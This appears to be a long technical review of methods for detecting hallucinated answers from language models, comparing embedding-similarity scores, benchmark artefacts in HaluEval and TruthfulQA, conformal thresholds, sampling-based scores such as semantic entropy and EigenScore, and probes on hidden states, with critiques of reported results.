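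In the May 2026 version of the taxonomy paper, Marín reports a mean AUROC of 0.805 for the ratio on HaluEval across five encoders. Plain cosine similarity was the stronger detector, reaching 0.941 with one of them. Marín defends the ratio by arguing that it also shows whether an answer drew on the context or stayed near the question, which a single similarity can't do. Some of the encoders' results look misplaced. Those for MiniLM match the five-encoder averages in the 2025 paper to three decimals, and those for Sentence-T5 match MiniLM's earlier results. Correcting them would hardly change the mean.

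An answer can have a high SGI even when the passage doesn't support it. If the dose is 5 mg in the passage and 50 mg in an otherwise identical answer, the answer's embedding will still be very close to the passage's.

### The Directional Grounding Index

For the many questions that come without a source, Marín proposes a second score, based on the direction from the question to the answer. The detector scales all embeddings to length 1, subtracts the question's vector from the answer's, and scales the difference to length 1. It does the same for a set of verified question-answer pairs and averages their directions into a single direction μ. The Directional Grounding Index (Γ) is the cosine between the new pair's direction and μ. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a low value marks the answer as unusual.

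In two dimensions, let q = (1, 0) and μ = (−0.6, 0.8). For the answer (0, 1), the difference from q is (−1, 1), or (−0.71, 0.71) after scaling to unit length. Γ is the dot product of this scaled difference with μ, about 0.99. For the answer (0.6, −0.8), the scaled difference is (−0.45, −0.89), and Γ is about −0.45.

The first results were very good. In a March 2026 version of the paper, Γ had an AUROC of 0.958 on 142 false answers about finance, medicine and law. But Marín had prepared these answers as typical examples of what the index should catch, such as invented institutions and mechanisms. On three datasets that other researchers had collected and labelled, Γ did much worse:

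| Dataset | Γ | Entailment model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiBio (GPT-3 biographies, 102 pairs) | 0.581 | 0.712 |
| FELM (general knowledge and writing, 81 pairs) | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| ExpertQA (32 specialist fields, 900 pairs) | 0.695 | 0.452 |

The index clearly beat the entailment model only on ExpertQA. The direction μ also depends heavily on where the verified pairs come from. With μ from WikiBio, the AUROC was 0.20 on FELM and 0.29 on ExpertQA, so the index mostly scored false answers as safer than true ones. With μ from ExpertQA, the AUROC on FELM was 0.82. Transferring μ between HaluEval's question-answering and dialogue sections reduced performance to about chance, and the two sections' mean directions were almost at right angles. One would expect this if μ mainly captured how the answers in a particular collection are written.

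### What makes HaluEval easy

ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers deliberately, not by mistake while trying to answer correctly. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gave it a question, the right answer and some background knowledge, and told it to act as a "hallucination answer generator". The instructions described four kinds of error, with examples: contradicting the background (such as changing "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70"), misunderstanding the question, answering at the wrong level of detail, and making an inference that the background does not support. ChatGPT wrote two false answers per question, one after receiving all the instructions at once and one after receiving them in stages, and then picked the more plausible one.

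The instructions also let the false answer have about five more words than the right one. If the right answer is "Conservative", the false one can be six words long. This helps explain why Volodichev and colleagues could separate these answers by word count alone, even though ChatGPT identified them correctly only 62.6% of the time.

To measure how much easier HaluEval's false answers are to detect than other errors, Marín compared three kinds of false answer. The test embeds a question, a correct answer and a false answer, and counts a success if the correct answer is closer to the question. Guessing would succeed half the time.

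| False answers | Success rate across four encoders |
|---|---|
| HaluEval (500 pairs) | 88–97% |
| Written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on request (212 pairs) | 73–76% |
| Written by a person (212 pairs, same questions) | 69–78% |

These are success rates for choosing between two answers when one is known to be correct. A detector normally has only one answer and needs a threshold that works across questions, which is harder. The human answers come from one English speaker without expertise in the nine fields covered, so they may reflect that person's habits.

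Marín attributes the high HaluEval scores to a trace left by prompting a model to fabricate, which would be absent when a deployed model makes a mistake unprompted. But Claude also wrote false answers on request, and they were no easier to spot than the human ones. A prompt to fabricate does not seem to leave an obvious trace by itself, so the cause is probably more specific to HaluEval, such as the difference in length and form.

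Length differences also appear outside HaluEval, including in errors the model wasn't prompted to make. *PhantomDataset* contains questions about financial filings and pairs each hallucinated answer with a correct one for the same question and source. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) counted an average of 76.5 words in the hallucinated answers and 35.0 in the correct ones, across 15,443 pairs. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that when Mistral was simply answering questions, the answers a model judge marked wrong also tended to be longer. Simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. Length may therefore be a real but crude warning sign. It can't show which claim is wrong, and a detector that relies on it will penalise thorough, correct answers.

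Marín's two papers also report opposite results on which answers lie closer to the question. In the 2025 paper, hallucinated HaluEval answers were closer than correct ones for all five encoders, and this accounted for most of the SGI's success. In the 2026 test, the correct answer was closer in at least 88% of pairs, so a detector that flagged answers for being close to the question would have failed. Two encoders appear in both studies, so the choice of encoder can't explain the reversal. Marín may have prepared the texts differently, for instance by embedding full sentences in one study and bare answers in the other.

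### Writing style in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions about subjects on which many people hold false beliefs. Each comes with truthful and false answers written by humans, so there is no prompted fabrication to detect. In the May 2026 version, Marín reports these AUROCs:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the question | 0.365 |
| Directional index, tested on held-out questions | 0.535 |
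| Logistic regression on the embeddings | 0.731 |

The cosine score rates answers closer to the question as more reliable. Its AUROC is below 0.5 because the false answers tend to be closer. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.635, so the similarities contain some information about which answers are false. The directional index's AUROC is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.473 to 0.600.

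Logistic regression, the linear probe described earlier, seems to find a useful signal in sentence embeddings. Marín attributes it to writing style. The truthful answers are longer and more hedged than the false ones, which are short and direct, as popular misconceptions often are. If so, the classifier learned to detect careful writing and would misclassify a carefully worded falsehood as truthful. In HaluEval the hallucinated answers are the longer ones, so a detector that had learned there to flag long answers would tend to flag the truthful ones here.

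The style explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Marín points to the reversed cosine score and the failure of the directional index. But the index averages only truthful answers, while logistic regression learns from both truthful and false ones, so the regression could pick up differences that the index misses. A more direct test would be to rewrite the answers in every pair to match in length and tone, and retrain the classifier. If the AUROC fell from 0.731 to about 0.5, style would be the likely explanation.

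### Are within-frame errors undetectable?

A within-frame error is a false answer that shares the topic, vocabulary and sentence form of the correct one, such as "U.S. Highway 70" instead of "U.S. Highway 60". Marín argues that a detector based on angles between contrastively trained embeddings "cannot, in principle" catch these errors, because contrastive training groups texts by how their words and topics occur together, and a true and a false sentence can be alike in that respect.

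This argument holds for two answers at exactly the same angles to the question and the source, because the SGI, like any other score that uses only those angles, is the same for both. But different sentences rarely produce exactly the same angles, so proving that detection is impossible would also require showing that the small differences in angle are unrelated to truth. Marín acknowledges that no such proof exists for contrastive encoders in general.

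Another problem is that Marín's taxonomy sorts errors partly by where they lie in embedding space. A false answer far from the region of plausible answers counts as a "confabulation", while one inside that region counts as a within-frame error. If an embedding-based detector catches an error, the error can be reclassified as a confabulation, so the result doesn't count against the claim that such detectors miss within-frame errors. Marín similarly suggests that the result on WikiBio is weak because the dataset mixes the two types. To make the claim testable, researchers would have to classify errors by their wording before embedding them.

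TruthfulQA is a poor test for this reason. Marín says its true and false answers share vocabulary, entities and sentence structure, but also attributes logistic regression's success to differences in length and tone. If those differences are large enough for a classifier to reach 0.731, many of the pairs do not share a sentence form.

The human-written answers provide better evidence. Marín separated subjects where answers follow a template, such as contract clauses and function signatures in programming, from those where answers explain how something works. The paired test's success rate was 56.9% for templates and 87.8% for explanations. This difference is statistically strong overall, but six of the nine subjects had fewer than 15 pairs. A false entry in a template changes little of the text, while a false explanation often brings in vocabulary from a neighbouring subject.

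These results suggest that simple distances are nearly useless for detecting within-frame errors, but the embeddings may still contain the necessary information. "Highway 60" and "Highway 70" have different vectors, and a classifier could learn from examples which one belongs with a particular road. It would be harder for the classifier to get this right for roads that were not in its training data. An experiment could test this by using sentences that are identical except for one name or number, training the classifier on some facts and testing it on others.

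### The cost of catching 95% of hallucinations

AUROC averages over easy and hard cases, so a detector that scores 0.8 may still be inadequate in practice. Someone using a detector in a hospital might need it to catch at least 95% of hallucinations, and want to know how many correct answers it would flag as a result. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) applies conformal prediction, a method for choosing thresholds with a statistical guarantee, to answers from retrieval systems.

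The method is guaranteed to catch at least 95% of hallucinations on average, whatever the risk score measures, if new hallucinations come from the same distribution as the known ones. With 19 known hallucinations, the threshold is the lowest of their risk scores. A new hallucination is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring below the other 19 and escaping detection. With 600 known hallucinations, the threshold would be the 30th-lowest score.

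The guaranteed 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. Sinha estimates that with about 600 examples, the actual rate typically varies by about one percentage point. The guarantee no longer holds if new hallucinations differ systematically from the calibration ones, for example after an update to the generating model. It also does not limit false alarms, so a method that flags 95% of all answers at random, including correct ones, can meet the target.

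Sinha posted a revised version of the paper in December 2025, a day after the first. Its detector combines three scores. One is the cosine distance between the answer and the closest sentence of the source, another comes from an entailment model, and the third is the share of the answer's words that hardly overlap with the source. The revised version reports these results for a 95% target:

| Test | Hallucinations caught | Correct answers flagged |
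|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with wrong answers taken from other documents | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |

Swapped answers are usually about a different subject, so their embeddings are easy to separate. On HaluEval, the detector reached its target by flagging every correct answer. Yet the same combination of scores had an AUROC of 0.81 on that dataset, and 0.83 with weights learned by a classifier.

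Sinha attributes the gap to the hardest hallucinations. The entailment model gave correct answers an average support score of 0.93 and hallucinated ones 0.42, but the scores for hallucinated answers fell into two groups, many near 0 and a sizeable minority near 1. To catch 95% of hallucinations, the entailment detector had to flag every answer scoring below 0.999, which included nearly every correct answer. The easy cases had raised the AUROC without making the hard ones easier to detect.

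The contrast here is between answers that researchers swapped and answers that a model fabricated. Sinha describes it as synthetic versus real hallucinations, but HaluEval's question-answering examples are also synthetic, since ChatGPT wrote the false answers on request. Sinha also plots scores for RAGTruth, which contains ordinary model outputs, and finds substantial overlap between correct and hallucinated answers, but gives no false-alarm rate for that dataset.

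The 100% figure also needs replication. Sinha defines the scores so that high values indicate hallucination, but the published rule flags answers *at or below* an upper threshold. Taken literally, this rule would catch about 95% of hallucinations but also flag correct answers with low risk scores, which is the pattern on HaluEval. The clean result on Natural Questions suggests that the code used a different rule, at least there. Even if the figure is right, it shows a limit of these three scores, not of everything an embedding might contain. On the same benchmark, Marín's cosine score had an AUROC of 0.941, while Sinha's embedding score had 0.72.

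Sinha also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge 200 HaluEval answers, and it flagged 7% of the correct ones (95% confidence interval 3.4% to 13.7%). The task was therefore solvable from the text, and the detector failed because of how it compared the answer with the source. GPT-4o-mini took 1.8 seconds per judgement, compared with 12 milliseconds for the combined scores.

### Retraining the encoder

If ordinary contrastive training puts true and false answers close together, an obvious response is to train the encoder on false answers. Yamada and Arase (2025), in *Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation*, do this with RAGTruth, where six language models responded to each input and annotators marked unsupported content. They formed triplets from the input a, a faithful output g₊ and a hallucinated output g₋, and trained with the triplet loss

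L = max(0, α + d(a, g₊) − d(a, g₋))

where d is 1 minus the cosine similarity and α is a margin. With α = 1, a faithful output at distance 0.2 and a hallucinated one at 0.3 give a loss of 0.9. The loss reaches zero only when the hallucinated output is at least 1 farther away than the faithful one. Both outputs respond to the same input, so recognising the topic is not enough to reduce the loss. At the same time, the model learns to classify outputs as faithful or hallucinated, and only this classifier is used on new answers.

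Before training, the distances for faithful and hallucinated outputs overlapped almost completely. Afterwards, their peaks were clearly apart. The improvement in detection was smaller:

| Detector | F1, all tasks | F1, summaries | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, classification only | 66.8 | 30.3 | 0.01 |
| RoBERTa, with triplet loss | 69.5 | 41.4 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 68.8 | 63.6 | 2.01 |

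RoBERTa, a small encoder with 125 million parameters, matched GPT-4o overall in about one-sixtieth of the time. But GPT-4o was far better on summaries, where a detector has to compare a long article with a short text. Yamada and Arase suggest that this comparison may be too difficult for such a small encoder.

The triplet loss mainly made the detector flag more answers. Recall, the share of hallucinated answers that it caught, rose from 58% to 83%, while precision fell from 78% to 60%. Lowering the original classifier's threshold might therefore achieve some of the same gain in F1. An AUROC would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report one. With Phi-3.5, a larger left-to-right model, F1 rose only from 68.5 to 68.6. The separate results for question answering contain an error. A precision of 62.7 and a recall of 88.7 give an F1 of 73.5, but the paper reports 60.4.

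*LettuceDetect* (2025) retrains ModernBERT as a joint encoder that labels unsupported tokens. Such detectors show that off-the-shelf embeddings are weak partly because of how they were trained. But these detectors learn to judge whether a supplied text supports an answer, and Yamada and Arase note that their method can't be used without a source text. If the question about the seasons came without one, the encoder would need to have the role of axial tilt stored in its weights, and training it to compare answers with restaurant data and news articles does little to teach it this.

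## Comparing many answers to the same question

A detector has more information if it can compare an answer with other answers to the same question. Language models usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so a model asked one question 150 times can give 150 different answers. Because the question is the same, any differences between the answers' vectors must come from the answers, and the detector doesn't have to encode the question.

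The additive score from the Australian example, s(q, a) = f(q) + g(a), shows why this helps. With a single question, f(q) is the same for every answer, so the ranking depends only on g(a). If the question is always "What is the capital of Australia?", "Sydney" is always wrong, and a detector that processes only the answer can learn to flag it. But the detector would need a different g for "What is the largest city in Australia?"

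### The clustering hypothesis

A question often has one correct answer and many wrong ones, which suggests that correct answers should lie closer together in embedding space than wrong ones. For example, a model asked repeatedly who won the 2020 Tour de France might sometimes name the winner, Tadej Pogačar, and otherwise name Primož Roglič, Egan Bernal or Chris Froome. The answers that name Pogačar should then be closer together than the rest.

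The hypothesis fails when a model repeats the same false answer. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) gives the example of a model completing "The capital of Myanmar is a city called". Some completions were correct and others were "Yangon", the former capital. If all the wrong completions are "Yangon", they cluster as tightly as the correct ones. If every completion is "Yangon", the answers have no spread, and a detector that treats agreement as a sign of truth will rate them as reliable. Correct answers can also scatter, for example when a model summarizes an article, because many different summaries can be accurate.

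Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these repeated errors. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original, according to an entailment model. They then tested several detectors, including semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all agree, H is 0, and if they split evenly between two meanings, H is 0.69. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

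The second result follows almost directly from the definition. Self-consistent errors have no spread, so they can at best tie with correct answers, which limits the AUROC to about 0.5. More importantly, Tan and colleagues found that on science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors. Different models rarely share these errors, however. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

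### Ten models and 300,000 answers

In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) tested the clustering hypothesis on ten open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 100 questions about recurring events, such as who won the Daytona 500 or the Booker Prize, and asked each question about both 2020 and 2022. Each model answered each of the 200 prompts 150 times, which produced 300,000 answers in all. A small sentence encoder then turned each answer into a vector of 384 numbers.

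Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the answers as genuine or hallucinated, and the researchers set aside those stating that the model did not know. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained any false claim or failed to answer the question. The prompt asked for extensive detail, so an answer that named the right winner could still count as hallucinated because of a wrong date. Claude's labels matched human judgements in 87.9% of 1,000 checks.

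For each model and prompt, Ricco and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of answers and sorted the distances into three distributions:

- D_GG contains the distances between two genuine answers.
- D_HH contains the distances between two hallucinated answers.
- D_GH contains the distances between a genuine and a hallucinated answer.

For example, 30 genuine and 120 hallucinated answers would give 435 distances between genuine answers (D_GG), 7,140 between hallucinated answers (D_HH) and 3,600 between genuine and hallucinated answers. The researchers compared D_GG with D_HH using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which the values in one distribution would have to shift to match the other. This Wasserstein distance was about three times as large as with randomly shuffled labels. It exceeded the average for shuffled labels on 87.6% of prompts, compared with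 roughly half expected from random labels.

The labels therefore do correspond to something in the embeddings, but the effect is small. The ratio

2 D_GH / (D_GG + D_HH)

computed from average distances, was 1.13. Two answers with different labels were thus only about 13% farther apart than two with the same label. Ricco and colleagues report that genuine answers were closer to one another than to hallucinated ones, as the hypothesis predicts, but the distributions overlapped substantially.

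### The Fisher direction

A distance in 384 dimensions includes many differences unrelated to correctness, such as length and phrasing. Fisher discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, uses labelled examples to find a single direction that separates two groups well. The version in this study is

v ∝ (S_W + λI)⁻¹ (μ_G − μ_H)

Here μ_G and μ_H are the average vectors of the genuine and hallucinated answers. The matrix S_W measures how much answers vary around the average of their own group, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The inverse gives less weight to directions in which answers with the same label differ a lot.

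Suppose there are two dimensions, the averages differ by (2, 1), and S_W has 8.8 and 0.8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With λ = 1.2, the value used in the study, the formula divides 2 by 10 and 1 by 2, so v is proportional to (0.2, 0.5). The second dimension gets more weight, even though the averages differ less along it, because answers within each group vary much less along it.

The dot product of each answer's vector x with this direction v is a single number, z = v·x. The average distance ratio rose from 1.13 to 7.26 when measured on these numbers.

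This increase is weak evidence on its own, because in 384 dimensions some direction can separate 150 answers under almost any labelling, including a random one. The paper does not describe testing the 7.26 ratio on separate answers or comparing it with a ratio from shuffled labels. Better evidence comes from classifying answers that were not used to find the direction.

### Label propagation against a simple baseline

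Ricco and colleagues ran this test with a method they call label propagation, which uses a few labelled answers to label the rest. For each prompt, they found the Fisher direction v from two-thirds of the answers, up to 100, and classified the remaining third. The method computes a new answer's distances along v to all the labelled genuine answers and compares them with the usual distances between genuine answers. It does the same for hallucinated answers, then assigns the label with the closer match. Over 20 random splits per prompt, accuracy averaged 87.2% and F1 averaged 90.7%.

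These figures look less impressive next to the base rate. On average, 80.9% of the answers were hallucinated, so a program that labelled every answer "hallucinated" would be 80.9% accurate. Its F1 would be about 89%, because it would catch every hallucination with a precision of 80.9%. The Fisher method therefore adds about 6 percentage points of accuracy and less than 2 points of F1. The gain varies greatly between models:

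| Model | Answers hallucinated | Accuracy | Gain over the base rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 87.6% | 86.8% | −0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.9% | 86.1% | 0.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 86.9% | 92.5% | 5.6 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 66.4% | 85.2% | 18.8 |
| Average of all ten | 80.9% | 87.2% | 6.3 |

Phi-4 had below-average accuracy but by far the largest gain. On Mistral-7B, the method did slightly worse than the blanket label. The average genuine answer from Mistral fell slightly on the hallucinated side of the decision rule, so the method probably labeled many genuine answers as hallucinated. Separate accuracies for genuine and hallucinated answers would have shown this more clearly than F1.

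The paper also tests the classification rule on projections that do not use the labels, including random directions and UMAP, a common method for mapping high-dimensional data. None exceeded about 74% accuracy, which is below the base rate. These projections should have worked better if correct answers formed an obvious cluster, so the useful signal seems to be a subtler difference that the method needs labels to find.

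It is unclear what that difference is. Removing word endings from the answers barely changed the accuracy (87.0%), which Ricco and colleagues take as evidence that the method relies on meaning. But removing word endings leaves names and length mostly intact. A natural baseline would check whether each answer contains the winner's name.

### Labels for every prompt

Each prompt needs its own labelled answers, because the direction that separates Pogačar from Roglič in answers about the Tour de France has no obvious use for a question about the Booker Prize. The study did not test whether a direction carries over to other prompts. Accuracy improved quickly up to about 30 labelled answers and levelled off around 50 to 60. Labelling answers requires knowing the correct one, so the method could save work in labelling a large research dataset but offers little to a user with a new question.

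The results also leave out the hardest prompts. Ricco and colleagues dropped a prompt for a given model if the model gave fewer than five genuine or fewer than five hallucinated answers to it. This removed 22.3% of prompts on average, from 12% for SOLAR-10.7B to 41.5% for Yi-1.5-9B, the model with the highest accuracy. It also removed every question that a model always got wrong, so the results exclude the counterexample of a model that repeats the same false answer every time.

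This selection also weakens the paper's conclusion that models hallucinate mainly because they fail to retrieve knowledge they have. Five correct answers in 150 is only 3%, which a model could reach by guessing. For example, Bayern Munich won the German football league in 2020 and 2022, so a model that names the most famous German club would be right both times.

### The 2025 distance detector

An earlier detector by some of the same researchers used distances without the Fisher projection. Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025), in *Hallucination Detection*, used GPT-4 to generate 64 questions about events between September 2022 and September 2023. Llama 2's training data ended before this period, so they labelled all its answers as hallucinated. Llama 3's data covered the period, so they labelled all its answers as genuine. They extracted keywords from each answer, embedded them with BERT, and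 classified new answers by their distances to the two groups.

Accuracy ranged from 47% to 66%, and guessing would get 50%. The best result used one keyword per answer and eight training answers per question. Since the labels depended entirely on which model wrote the answer, the detector may have learned to tell Llama 2's style from Llama 3's. The detector also pooled the answers to all 64 questions, so it did not benefit from holding the question fixed.

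The 2025 detector, with 66% accuracy, and the 2026 method, with 87.2%, eliminated about the same share of their baselines' errors. The 2025 detector eliminated 32% of the errors that guessing would make (16 of 50 percentage points), and the 2026 method eliminated 33% of the errors made by labelling every answer hallucinated (6.3 of 19.1 points). However, the 2025 figure is the best of many settings.

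### EigenScore

The spread of answers can also serve as a risk score without any labels. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, proposed EigenScore, which uses the generating model's hidden states instead of a separate sentence encoder. The model answers a question K times, and the method takes the last token's hidden state from a middle layer for each answer. It subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's own entries, then collects the dot products between all the vectors in a K × K matrix C. The score is

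E = (1/K) ln det(C + αI) = (1/K) (ln λ₁ + … + ln λ_K)

where λ₁ to λ_K are now the eigenvalues of C + αI, and α = 0.001 keeps the logarithms finite. The determinant of C is the square of the volume that the vectors span, so it is zero if they all point the same way. Take two answers whose vectors have length 1. If the vectors are identical, the eigenvalues are 2.001 and 0.001, and E is −3.1. If they are at right angles, both eigenvalues are 1.001, and E is about 0. A higher score means more disagreement and therefore a higher estimated risk.

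In the original tests, with ten samples per question, EigenScore had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84 on four question-answering datasets. It beat perplexity (a measure of how improbable the model found its own answer) on three of them but did worse on TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words. Chen and colleagues recognised that EigenScore would not detect false answers that the model repeated, so they clipped extreme values in the hidden states to make the model less overconfident. This raised EigenScore's AUROC by only about 0.01.

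Those tests used models from 2022 and 2023 and counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to a reference. Later studies with newer models and other labels found weaker results:

| Test | Labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| *INSIDE* (2024) | Similarity to a reference | 0.77–0.84 |
| *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) | ROUGE-L | 0.76 and 0.82 |
| Same study | Model judge | 0.69 and 0.66 |
| Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet* | Model judge | 0.59–0.64 |

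The two values from *The Illusion of Progress* are averages over three datasets for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. With ROUGE-L labels, EigenScore performed about as well as in the original paper, so the drop comes from the change in labels rather than the newer models. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers as wrong because they overlap less with a short reference, and long answers probably also vary more between samples. When the prompt included five example answers, which made the format more uniform, the two averages under the model judge rose to 0.75 and 0.69.

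*OpenHalDet* used less favourable settings, with five samples instead of ten and hidden states averaged over the answer. Even so, all its sampling methods used the same five samples. A version of SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether the samples contradict the main answer, scored 0.63 to 0.74 on questions. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, scored 0.67 to 0.76. EigenScore did better on mathematics, at 0.66 to 0.82, but was close to chance on summaries, at 0.50 to 0.54.

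EigenScore gives one score per question, so it can't rank different answers to that question. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested it on true and false answers supplied by benchmarks, but computed the score from answers the model sampled without seeing the supplied ones. Its AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.53 across three models and four datasets. Aiersilan attributes this to a mismatch between the test and the method, since the samples contain no information about which answer the benchmark supplied. Like f(q) in the Australian example, the score can reflect how likely a model is to get a question wrong, but it is the same for "Sydney" and "Canberra".

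## Reading reliability from a language model's hidden states

Unlike EigenScore, a probe on the hidden states can give "Sydney" and "Canberra" different scores, and it needs only one answer. It also adds little computation if the generating model's hidden states are available. Su and colleagues' detector, MIND, took 0.05 seconds to check an answer that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model had taken 1.52 seconds to write. SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated samples, took at least 15 seconds.

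### From an answer to a risk score

The usual procedure is:

1. Collect questions with labelled answers. The model may write the answers itself or read answers that someone else supplied.
2. Pass each question and answer through the model as one sequence and save the hidden states.
3. Choose layers and tokens, and pool their hidden states into one vector.
4. Train a probe to predict the label from this vector.
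5. Test the probe on questions left out of training.

Pooling discards most of what the model computed. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state, so an answer of 20 tokens produces about two million numbers. A probe trained on all of them would easily overfit a dataset of a few thousand questions. Keeping only one token's hidden state at one layer reduces the probe's input to 3,584 numbers.

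The final test is easy to get wrong when a dataset has several answers to each question. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, generated ten answers per question. If a random three-quarters of the answers go into the training set, about 94% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰) will have answers in both the training and test sets. A probe can then identify the question and score its test answers by how often the training answers to it were wrong. Splitting the answers at random raised the AUROC of two detectors by 0.02 to 0.13 compared with keeping each question's answers together. The released code for one of these detectors splits answers at random.

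### SAPLMA and MIND

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier called SAPLMA on a language model's hidden activations as the model read or generated statements. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), a later re-test, describes the design. OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B read true and false statements on six topics. For each model, Azaria and Mitchell trained a separate small neural network on each of layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising facts about a topic.

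Later researchers replaced the neural network with linear classifiers. *Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that SAPLMA was trained only on affirmative statements, and that classifiers trained this way fail on negated ones. Papers disagree about which tokens SAPLMA used. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an average over all tokens, while Aiersilan describes the last token, so results reported for "SAPLMA" in different papers may come from different detectors.

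MIND used text that the model had written itself, the Wikipedia continuations described earlier. Su and colleagues generated 5,000 training and 5,000 test examples with Llama-2-13B-Chat and compared several ways of pooling:

| Layer | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Average of all | 0.6529 |
| Last | Average of all | 0.6986 |
| Average of all | Average of all | 0.7054 |
| Average of all | Last | 0.6986 |
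| Last | Last | 0.7123 |
| Last | Average of all, averaged with the last | 0.7191 |

They chose the last token of the last layer, which is simple and nearly as good as the best option. Most of the gaps are small. With 5,000 test examples, chance alone could produce differences of about 0.01, so only the first layer is clearly worse. The comparison doesn't include any middle layer on its own.

Su and colleagues then tested both detectors on HELM, a set of passages written by six models and checked by people. MIND's scores correlated with the human labels for single sentences at 0.43 to 0.52, and SAPLMA's at −0.14 to 0.05. (The paper also reports "AUC" values, but several are below 0.5 where the correlation is positive, so they are probably not AUROCs.) Su and colleagues suggest that SAPLMA had overfitted to statements the model had not generated. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, MIND's correlation was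 0.49 when it was trained on that model's own text and 0.24 when it was trained with the model reading text by OPT-7B.

### Which layer to use

Early layers mostly represent the words themselves, while the last layer has to prepare the prediction of the next token. *HALT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the last few layers discard information about confidence because picking a token doesn't require it. This is only a hypothesis, but most studies find the strongest signal of reliability before the last layer, including *HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which divided each model's layers into thirds.

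| Study | Model | Best layers |
|---|---|---|
| Aiersilan | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | 13–18 of 32 |
| Aiersilan | Qwen2.5-7B | 19–25 of 28 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 16–18 of 28 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (base version) | 3–15 of 32 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | About 20 of 28 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | About 14 of 32 |
| Tong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B | Middle third, in five of six tests |

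Sharma and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B are an exception. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.916 with layers 3 to 11 and fell steadily to 0.878 with layers 23 to 31. Aiersilan found later peaks with the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Knowing that a model is Llama-3.1-8B therefore isn't enough to determine the best layer, and researchers have to find it with validation data.

The choice of layer also matters less than one might expect. With Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.875 at its best layer and 0.823 at the embedding layer, where the vectors do not yet depend on context. The embedding-layer score can only come from which tokens the answers contained. On TyDiQA, where each question comes with a passage, the AUROC rose more, from 0.765 at the embedding layer to 0.882.

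Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, avoid choosing a layer. They train a linear probe on one attention head in each of the m layers and average the probes' raw outputs, the sums w·h + b before σ turns them into probabilities:

L̄ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ) / m

Averaging the probes' outputs beat the probe on the single layer that did best in training in all 18 combinations of six models and three sets of statements, by 0.006 to 0.052 AUROC. Learning a separate weight for each layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.007, because the layers largely carried the same information. MIND gained nothing from averaging hidden states across layers, perhaps because the same coordinate can mean different things in different layers. Averaging the probes' outputs avoids this problem, since each probe has already turned its layer's hidden state into a risk score.

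### Which tokens to use

The last token's hidden state may retain little about an early mistake, and averaging over all tokens can dilute the signal from a single wrong name. Taking the maximum in each dimension preserves an isolated spike but loses its position. The maximum also reflects the answer's length, since it is usually higher over 50 tokens than over five.

Bhatnagar and colleagues compared these options on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B. The last token reached an AUROC of 0.932, the average 0.921 and the maximum 0.909. A small transformer that learned how much weight to give each token did slightly better, at 0.940.

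Sharma and colleagues keep more of the data. For each of nine layers, they record the maximum of every feature across the answer's tokens, its 5th and 95th percentiles, and how much it changes from one layer to the next. They then compress each of these summaries from both sides:

G = U_Lᵀ X U_F

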